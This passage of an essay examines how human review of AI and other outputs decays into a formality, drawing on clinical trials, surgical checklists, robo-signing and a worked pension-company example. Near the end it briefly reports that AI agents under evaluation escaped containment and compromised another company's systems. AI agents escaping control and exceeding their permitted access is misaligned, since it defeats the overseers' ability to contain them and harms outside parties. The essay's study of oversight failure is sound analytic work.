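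Physicians may also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people overrule a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. This aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. The same article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

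Some studies find that people improve on an AI's work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes one by Tailor and colleagues, in which thirteen specialists rated the quality of answers to 21 questions of the kind that patients ask about the retina. The answers came from several chatbots, from experts, and from experts working with GPT-4. The experts working with GPT-4 got the highest ratings and took less time than experts writing alone. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science research can be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but not better than people working without AI.

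The heart-sound study shows both patterns. Once the AI's reliability dropped to 60% or less, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it. A hospital that compared its physicians only with the AI would conclude that their review was working, and would miss the harm that a comparison with unaided physicians would show.

### AI drafts in everyday practice

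Clinicians now also review text that an AI drafts in their name. Many American patients can message their care team through an online portal, and some health systems have a language model draft the reply for a clinician to edit and send. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarize, cancer specialists reviewed replies to 100 invented patient messages and judged that about 7% of the AI's drafts could cause severe harm or death if sent unchanged.

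So far, clinicians seem to edit the drafts heavily. In one live system that Hu and colleagues cover, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% in a later period, after nurses joined the trial. Only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. In another, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance, and the drafts did not shorten the time they took to reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

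The pattern is similar for visit notes, which some clinics draft with software that listens to the consultation. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edited most of these notes before signing, most heavily in the section with the diagnosis and treatment plan. Those with complex cases reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details.

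A randomized trial in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying an AI's assessments by comparing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans.

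This is evidence against the idea that clinicians sign whatever the machine produces. It does not show what share of errors they catch, because nobody in these studies knew which drafts were wrong. A physician can shorten a message and soften its tone without noticing that the dose is wrong. Clinicians also choose which drafts to use and will naturally discard clumsy ones, so the mistakes most likely to survive are those in fluent, sensible-sounding drafts.

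Most of these studies were also pilots of a new tool. People tend to look closely at something unfamiliar, and a clinician who rewrites nearly every draft is constantly reminded that drafts need work. Those reminders will stop if the drafts improve until most need no changes.

### Skill after months or years of routine

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show automation bias, but it can't show how people will review an AI that has been right nearly every time for three years. The Greek teachers graded one exercise each. Qazi's physicians saw errors in half of their cases, which gave them far more reason for suspicion than a good product would, so their catch rate may be higher than in routine use. On the other hand, physicians who work with the same system for years may learn where it is weak, and they often find out later what was wrong with the patient. The short experiments don't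 show which of these effects is larger.

The best evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software can draw a box around possible growths in the video. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced physicians in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such software, counting only examinations done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these examinations in which physicians found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

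A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each physician worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the physicians found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

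| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced physicians while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it.

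The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the physicians were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas in Norway they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people have to work without AI again. It would then be closer to a lapse of attention than to a loss of skill, and a clinic that uses AI every day would never see the recovery.

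The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a considerable loss. For the experienced physicians, the 95% confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23% after AI, which would be a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced physicians did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But physicians normally improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss.

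All three studies measured how well physicians find growths without help. A physician who signs off on an AI-assisted examination needs a slightly different skill, noticing growths that the software failed to mark. Someone could still be good at finding growths without help and yet, when the software is on, stop searching the parts of the screen where no box appears.

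## How sign-off across an organization becomes a formality without a decision

In the experiments with physicians and teachers, reviewers mostly decided for themselves how much effort to make. In an organization, other people decide how many items a reviewer gets, how long each one may take and what goes into the log. Sign-offs were becoming formalities in this way before anyone used AI, and there are good data on this from surgery and mortgage lending.

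### Surgical checklists in the record and on video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Surgical teams go through it aloud in three parts: a sign-in before anesthesia, a time-out before the first cut, and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room with video of them. One nurse ticked all the items on a computer. The researchers counted an item as completed on the video if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

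| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (15 items) | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out (8 items) | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out (5 items) | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

Every team held a time-out, but the median length was 0.7 minutes, or about five seconds per item. In at least 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse ticked all eight time-out items, but no team covered more than six on the video. The records also showed a sign-out in 93% of operations, although teams held one in only 80%.

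Silent checking may explain part of the gap, since a nurse can see that a patient is in the correct position without anyone mentioning it. But everyone in the room had agreed to be filmed and may have been more careful than usual.

In a much larger study, *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American hospitals. An administrator who counted only time-outs would have seen almost perfect compliance, because teams held one in 98.4% of operations. But teams completed only 31% of the time-out's prompts when they had first introduced themselves to each other, and 19% when they had not.

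Teams can also complete the form when it is no longer useful. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* found that teams mostly did the sign-in after the time-out. A nurse assistant usually handed the form to the nurse anesthetists, who filled it in without the rest of the team. By then the patient was already under anesthesia, so it was too late to ask about the risk of airway problems.

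*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on a Belgian study of 212 blood vessel procedures, points out that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results. In the study, more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. Years of uneventful operations may have made the checklist look unnecessary to them, and senior surgeons may also find it easier to skip a step without anyone objecting.

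### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take back a house, and it supports its case with affidavits, or sworn statements. Jeffrey Stephan ran the team that processed these documents at the mortgage company GMAC. According to ABA Journal, he was supposed to check that each one was correct and legally justified and to sign it in front of a notary, but he admitted that he only signed.

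Stephan testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica. In a 160-hour working month, that left about 1 to 1.6 minutes for each document, even if he did nothing else. Anyone at GMAC who knew how many documents he signed could have found the gap with this calculation, whereas finding the one in the surgical checklists took cameras.

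Other signers relied on their staff. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents at Chase, testified that she did not have personal knowledge of their contents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". This arrangement might have been adequate if the staff had checked the contents and the court had known that the knowledge was theirs. At GMAC, Stephan's team had not verified the information either.

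In September 2010, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states while it reviewed its procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a small number of people sign a large number of affidavits and other legal documents. ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed.

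### Seven reasonable steps

Suppose a pension company uses a language model to draft replies to customers' letters. Its policy requires a reviewer to compare every draft with the customer's file before it goes out. The model drafts 100 replies a day and 5% contain an error. A reviewer handles 40 drafts in a 480-minute day, or 12 minutes per draft.

First, errors become rarer. The supplier releases a better model and the company's IT manager installs it, as any competent manager would. The error rate falls to 0.5%. A reviewer who used to see about two faulty drafts a day would now see one a week.

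The head of customer service has a backlog and a model that hardly ever makes mistakes, so she extends it to emails and chat messages, and the volume rises to 2,000 drafted replies a day. AI can greatly increase one person's output. The Currency describes Nick Lichtenberg, a journalist at the business magazine Fortune, who often uses AI tools to turn press releases and analysts' notes into articles that he edits. In six months he produced more stories than any of his colleagues did in a year.

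Next, the finance director has to decide how many reviewers to pay for. At 12 minutes per draft, the company would need 50, up from two and a half positions before. Reviewers now change very few drafts, so 50 looks absurd. The figure she has is the number of drafts a reviewer can clear in a day. She settles on just over four positions and probably thinks this is generous.

The team leader assigns each reviewer 480 drafts, which leaves one minute for each. She doesn't tell anyone to skim, but a minute is long enough to read a reply and too short to also open the customer's file, so the reviewers stop comparing the two. This is practical drift, because the policy still requires the comparison. Rasmussen's two gradients, toward lower cost and less effort, both push in this direction.

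Health care has a similar shortage of time. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention. Price makes the same point in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) and proposes giving clinicians clear, limited oversight roles so that they are not set up to fail.

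In the fifth step, a software designer adds a box where reviewers must explain each rejection, because the explanations help improve the model. Approving a draft takes one click. If filling in the box takes five minutes, each rejection puts the reviewer five drafts behind, so a reviewer with a vague doubt has a good reason to approve the draft. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters were not ready.

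A compliance officer has to tell the board whether human review of AI-drafted replies is working. The system counts signatures automatically, but someone would have to recheck a sample of drafts thoroughly to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and nobody has the time or budget for that. So she accurately reports that reviewers approved 100% of replies before they went out, which doesn't show how many errors they caught.

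Finally, new reviewers learn the job by watching experienced ones read a draft for a minute and click approve. They have never seen a 12-minute review, so they don't think of this as a shortcut. At this point, the drift has become normalization of deviance. If somebody updates the training manual to match current practice, an auditor will find that everybody follows the manual.

Seven people made these decisions, counting the colleague who trained the newcomers, and none of them decided to stop checking. Each was answering a different question, such as how to clear a backlog or what to report to the board. Nobody was responsible for asking whether the review still caught errors. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a similar gap in hospitals, where responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clear.

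The steps can happen in a different order, and an organization can stop at any of them. A finance director who knew the catch rate might have paid for more reviewers or refused to extend the model to new work.

### More accurate replies and more escaped errors

The number of errors that reach customers each day is

*E* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of drafts, *e* the share with an error and *c* the catch rate. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 20% as the time per draft shrinks and errors become rare.

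| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per day | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share with an error | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors per day | 5 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 4 | 2 |
| Errors that reach customers | 1 | 8 |
| Minutes of review per error caught | 300 | 1,000 |

The volume is 20 times higher, the error rate is a tenth of what it was, and reviewers miss four times as large a share of the errors, so eight times as many errors escape. Even if reviewers still caught 80% of errors, twice as many would escape as before. To keep escaped errors at one a day, reviewers would have to catch 90%.

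The fall to 20% is an assumption, but not an extreme one, because the testers in Anthropic's study did worse. However, people did much better in tests where bad requests were common.

Each customer is still better off, because the chance of an error in a given reply has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. If the errors are minor, the company has probably made a good choice. But most of the improvement comes from the better model. Without any review, the error rate would be 0.5%, so four full-time reviewers reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points.

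Anyone who used the logged corrections to estimate how good the model is would also overestimate it. Reviewers used to correct 4% of drafts and now correct 0.1%, which looks like a fortyfold improvement, but the real improvement is tenfold. A manager who takes 0.1% as the error rate may decide the model is ready for riskier work, such as advising customers whether to transfer their pensions.

The company is also poorly protected if the model gets worse. If a faulty update raised the error rate back to 5%, the model would produce 100 faulty replies a day, and at a catch rate of 20%, 80 of them would reach customers. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share once errors became common, but they would still have only a minute for each draft.

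### Newsrooms where the writer checks

Some Norwegian newspapers have so far avoided several of these steps. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Trattner describes how VG, the country's largest newspaper, uses an AI model to propose headlines, search terms and similar details for the 200 or so articles it publishes daily. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

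The volume is high but spread over many people. Trattner found time estimates at another paper, Bergens Tidende. Reporters there publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each. An editor there estimates that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and that a second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing it by hand would take three to five minutes. The reporter can check quickly because they wrote the story and know what the summary should contain.

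A newsroom can therefore publish more stories without spending less time checking each one, as long as the number of checkers grows with the number of stories. If VG instead gave all 200 articles to one editor, checking them at one or two minutes each would take three to seven hours a day, and that editor would not have written any of them.

There is less evidence that these checks work than that they take place. The same editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. Neither estimate includes errors that nobody noticed. Trattner says that none of the newsrooms had measured the cost of checking, and he discloses that Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund his research center.

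Columbia Journalism Review reports similar safeguards in a Cleveland newsroom where AI writes articles from material that reporters supply. An editor and the reporters both check each article, including the quotations, which the AI is most likely to get wrong. The newsroom says errors come up but none has reached publication. Here too, the people who gathered the facts help check the article. Someone editing an AI's version of a press release has a harder task, because they may not know what the release left out.

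Software companies face the same choice over who checks AI-written code. A developer who asked for a small change knows what it should do, while a colleague who reviews other people's changes all day has to work that out first. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers in public projects approved more AI-written code and commented less as they gained experience. This is consistent with sign-off becoming a formality, but it is weak evidence about large firms, where managers set reviewers' workloads.

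### Clinical AI after launch

Hospitals seem to put more effort into checking AI before deployment than after. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved physicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

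Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is too strong. A study may omit an existing monitoring arrangement, and clinicians may keep checking individual outputs without a formal program. The sample is also small. Even if the twelve studies were randomly selected and reported everything, up to 22% of deployments could have formal oversight, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound for a run of successful flights.

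The finding still matters for sign-off because a physician who approves one output at a time can't easily notice that the system as a whole is getting worse, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Without monitoring after launch, a hospital also can't learn how often its physicians catch errors. Like the pension company's compliance officer, it would have little more than the approvals.

### Cigna and nominal review by design

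Sometimes a company builds a review that can't catch much. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, company doctors signed off on the denials in batches, without seeing the patients' records, according to former employees.

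Internal documents obtained by ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per case would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

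Cigna's doctors spent even less time per case than Stephan did, but unlike at the pension company, somebody designed the system to work this way. The software let doctors deny claims without opening any files, so the practice didn't develop gradually. An investigator can look for the people who approved such a design and ask for their reasons. In a case of drift, the investigator would find seven people who could each give a good explanation.

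Cigna still needed the signature because many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files. The company also had little reason to fear mistakes. Former employees said it knew that many patients would pay a bill rather than bother to appeal, so a wrongful denial often saved money and produced no complaint.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have since sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint alleges that Cigna broke state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna has defended the technology as a way to verify the codes that identify diagnoses and treatments on a claim. If that were all the system did, 1.2 seconds might be enough, since software can compare codes without a doctor, but it would then be unclear what the doctor's signature added.

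### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Most AI-written news summaries and computer code fall outside the article.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence,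 training and authority, and support them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 addresses some of the seven steps better than others. A reviewer without authority to refuse an output would clearly be a problem under the Act. But the Act sets no minimum review time per item or minimum catch rate, and does not require anyone to test reviewers with known errors. A company could give its reviewers training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still assign them 480 items a day. A regulator might argue that people cannot oversee a system effectively at that pace, but would have to show it case by case.

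The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement for separate checks is important because Westbrook and colleagues rarely saw two nurses check a dose independently. Two signatures in a log would not show whether the second person had looked at the face or only at the first person's answer.

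## How to tell harmful drift from useful adaptation

Perrow's objection to accident studies is that investigators might have found just as many departures from procedure in an organization where nothing went wrong. A critic could therefore accept all the findings about NASA and northern Iraq and still doubt that drift explains the accidents.

### Searching the records after an accident

Suppose an investigator compares one day's work with 200 written rules, and people break each rule on 2% of days, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one violation is

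1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

and the average number is four. An accident on a day picked at random would nearly always come with a few violations to blame, even if none of them had any effect.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it, makes those violations look worse. Greasing an aircraft's tail screw every eight months looked acceptable to a regulator in 1996 and reckless after the crash. Perrow raised a separate problem, selection on the outcome. It remains even when a careful investigator resists hindsight bias, because the sample contains no accident-free organizations.

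A fair test would match each organization that had an accident with accident-free ones that used the same technology under similar workloads. Reviewers who did not know which organizations had accidents would look for drift, using a definition fixed in advance. They would need equally detailed records for both groups, which is difficult because a public inquiry uncovers far more than an ordinary audit.

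Suppose such a study found drift in 90% of the organizations with accidents. If it also found drift in 90% of those without, drift would be useless as a warning sign. If it found drift in only 30% of those without, and one organization in 1,000 has an accident each year, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 330 with drift and 1 in 7,000 without it. The difference is large, but 99.7% of the drifting organizations would still have no accident that year.

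Some evidence suggests that good organizations also have many violations. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a comparison of two highly regarded children's hospitals, where staff reported similar levels of violations when giving medicines. The levels differed between wards and between steps of the work, and violations were more likely in emergencies. The comparison does not show that these violations were harmless.

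### Thirty-three studies and few measurements

In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on the concept from high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers, and kept 33 after removing those that were irrelevant, unavailable or only about the space shuttles. Fourteen of these were about health care, nine were about energy, chemicals and other process industries, and the rest covered fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

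One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven factors. Four describe the organization: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The other three are growing used to a risk, the lack of bad consequences, and how the organization responds to early warnings. In one example, train drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let them go faster. In another, clinicians disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anesthesia, to free the operating room sooner.

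Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 health care papers, but growing used to risk appeared in only three, compared with eight of the nine papers on process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals may keep this kind of normalization hidden. But the papers may just emphasize different things.

Very little of this research involves measurement. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the others were case studies. (The review says 13 papers remained after the first 21, which makes 34.) The rest mostly used interviews, focus groups and observation. None of the study types the review lists compares organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested.

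The review included only papers that discussed normalization of deviance or risk normalization. Finding the concept's usual elements in those papers shows that writers in many industries describe it similarly, but not how common the process is. Barkett and colleagues therefore read too much into the review when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined.

Sedlar and colleagues mention few counts, but one, from a 2013 paper by Dillon and three colleagues, is of anomalies reported by NASA staff. Staff reported fewer and fewer over the missions leading up to the loss of Challenger, and again before the loss of Columbia. Dillon and her colleagues thought that staff had probably got used to the anomalies rather than fixed them. These counts are better evidence than an anecdote, but both declines ended in a disaster. If reports had declined in a similar way in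 a program that never lost a vehicle, the figures would be much weaker evidence of harmful drift.

### Violations that help

René Amalberti and colleagues argued in 2006 that violations in health care can be a sign of safety, because very safe systems have many rules to violate and many defenses to bypass. In such systems, violations may become more frequent than errors. An inspector who only counted violations might therefore rank a careful hospital below a careless one with few rules.

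In Amalberti and colleagues' extension of Rasmussen's migration model, departures from procedure appear, stabilize, and then may either recede or progress to harm. Most continue to have only minor safety consequences. Because these departures help people get more done and enjoy their work more, managers often tolerate or encourage them. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a paper on community pharmacies, notes that people sometimes break procedures with explicitly good intentions.

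On this account, managers cannot eliminate violations but can manage them, with a different mix of measures at each stage. They can relax unnecessary constraints, encourage colleagues to keep an eye on one another, and restrain the few people whose violations are dangerous. The Danish physicians who wrote "urgent ++" on referrals needed a constraint relaxed, since a procedure with more than two categories would have made their habit official.

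The model helps explain why pressure to save money and effort does not push every organization into an accident. But inferring safety from stability is risky, because the separate habits of the helicopter and fighter crews over Iraq were also stable until the shootdown. Tolerance of deviations may also spread. *‘Broken hospital windows’* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) discusses whether visible disorder in a hospital encourages more of it, as one theory holds for city neighborhoods, and suggests that the question may need study.

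### Four questions to ask before an accident

Four questions help people tell harmful drift from useful adaptation before they know how things will turn out. The number of departures from procedure and how long they have lasted don't separate the two.

| Question | Sign of useful adaptation | Sign of harmful drift |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people who rely on the rule know about the departure? | They adjust their own work | They count on a protection that has gone |
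| Does anyone measure its effects? | Someone compares errors or near misses before and after | The only evidence is that nothing terrible has happened |
| Can people reverse it in time? | Problems show up early, and people can undo them | The first clear sign is the harm itself |
| What makes the practice change? | New information about the danger | Deadlines, costs or workload |

It is hard to tell why a single change was made, because most changes have several reasons, but a series of changes is easier to judge. Safety information is sometimes reassuring and sometimes worrying, so a practice that responds to it should become looser at some times and stricter at others. If every change saves time, even after a near miss, production pressure is the more likely explanation.

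These four questions come from the same accidents that raise the problem of selection, so the problem applies to them too. A departure could fail all four and never hurt anyone. The questions are most useful for deciding which departures to investigate first.

### The midair collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

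The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran down the east bank of the Potomac and passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

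The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes a "gradual normalization" of visual separation, which the rules allowed, as the main way of managing mixed helicopter and airplane traffic. This is close to Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance. The FAA's rules also required an annual review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had carried out these reviews for the Washington area. That finding fits Snook's idea of practical drift better.

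NTSB chairwoman Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) gave Congress the report's analysis, including several counts of close encounters around the airport.

| What the source counted | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Cockpit alerts telling crews how to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
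| Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Airplanes within 1,000 feet of helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 (4,067 in all) |
| Airplanes within 500 feet of helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 (348 in all) |

At 390 a month, there were about 15,000 encounters in 39 months without a collision. For estimating the yearly risk, this is only three and a quarter years of evidence, however many encounters there were. By the rule of three, those years alone cannot rule out a rate of about 0.9 collisions a year.

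Many of the people who depended on the arrangement did not understand it. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's altitude kept them clear of airliners. Two of the four pilots interviewed at the airline had never heard of the helicopter routes. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that others might have done the same.

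Hardly anyone used the available data to measure the danger. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls. According to Homendy, the reviews focused largely on whether people had complied with regulations, so they were likely to miss a danger that the regulations permitted. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its brigade had no reports of near midair collisions on file.

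The practice was easy to reverse. Enough controllers were on duty that evening to handle helicopters and airplanes separately, and the FAA removed the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks after the crash. There was far less time to correct a single mistake in the air. Less than 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but they missed the instruction because one of them had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds.

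Safety information reached the FAA but did not change the route. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet at about the same place in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why it wasn't adopted. The FAA also rejected their request to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.

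Meanwhile, controllers coped with heavy traffic by "making it work", as the tower's operations manager put it. In 2023 or 2024 (the NTSB's analysis gives both years), the tower stopped requiring supervisors to record why they had combined the helicopter and airplane positions. Pressure was one reason for combining them, but some controllers also thought it improved their awareness, because they no longer had to coordinate with a colleague.

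Controllers identified the danger in their proposals more than a decade before the collision, which is good evidence against hindsight bias. Selection bias is harder to rule out because the FAA had no standard measure of when aircraft were too close, so it is difficult to tell whether 390 encounters a month was unusual. After the crash, the agency analyzed helicopter routes at other airports and found hazards there too, but it did not include Reagan National in that analysis.

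The evidence that practice was changing is also weaker than the evidence that it was dangerous. The monthly averages show no trend. When airplanes were landing toward the north, controllers sent 6.6% of them to runway 33 in 2024, down from 7.4% in 2018, according to the NTSB. Traffic was growing and the tower had loosened its record-keeping, but the route had been hazardous for years. Much of this case looks like long acceptance of a known danger rather than gradual drift.

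### Coding-agent users who interrupt more

The answers to the four questions are mixed for experienced users of coding agents, who approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An employer may not know about this change, and the interruption rate is weak evidence of how much harm users prevent. A developer with good backups can undo most bad edits but not a leak of customer data.

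The cause of the change is also unclear. A user who returns to manual approval for sensitive work, or after a serious incident, is responding to danger, while one who only ever widens permissions is probably saving time. Both could have the same interruption rate, so researchers would need to follow each user's settings and tasks over several months to tell the two apart.

### AI developers' safety policies

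Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the disasters they studied and argue that all four now operate at once in the companies that build AI models.

| Mechanism | How it works | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove their case | Competition among companies and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Good test scores and uneventful releases |
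| Structural secrecy | The division of work keeps warnings from decision-makers | Separate safety and product teams, and resignations by safety researchers |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did before the Challenger launch, but they cite four works on AI competition and risk, three of them published before 2019, rather than the record of any release decision. The word "erosion" is also doubtful, because AI had little outside oversight to erode. The paper itself describes that oversight as still embryonic. At Boeing, by contrast, company employees had taken over much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally supervised.

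Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in their argument. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They say the resignations and revised safety policies could reflect normalization, but could also reflect companies learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that people in AI safety know far more about such risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

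Several AI companies publish policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what precautions they will then take. A proposed test could show whether companies revise these policies because they are learning or because they are normalizing danger. Researchers would code each revision as stricter or more permissive, and compare its date with the dates of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing danger, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

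OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident is a good test case because a company that was learning should have tightened its rules for such evaluations afterward, or explained why the existing rules were adequate.

Barkett and colleagues list the test as future work, and nobody appears to have published a result. It would be difficult to run well. Developers can be right to loosen a rule after learning that a feared capability is harmless, so coders would have to judge the evidence behind each revision as well as its direction. If rivals release models every few weeks, almost every revision will follow a competitive event. The sample is also small. With ten revisions, each equally likely to go either way by chance, at least nine would have to go in the predicted direction for the result to be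 statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Even a clear result would cover only the written policies. A company could keep strict rules on paper while its staff stopped following them, and a researcher who saw only the published policies would find no change.

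## Independent technical authority

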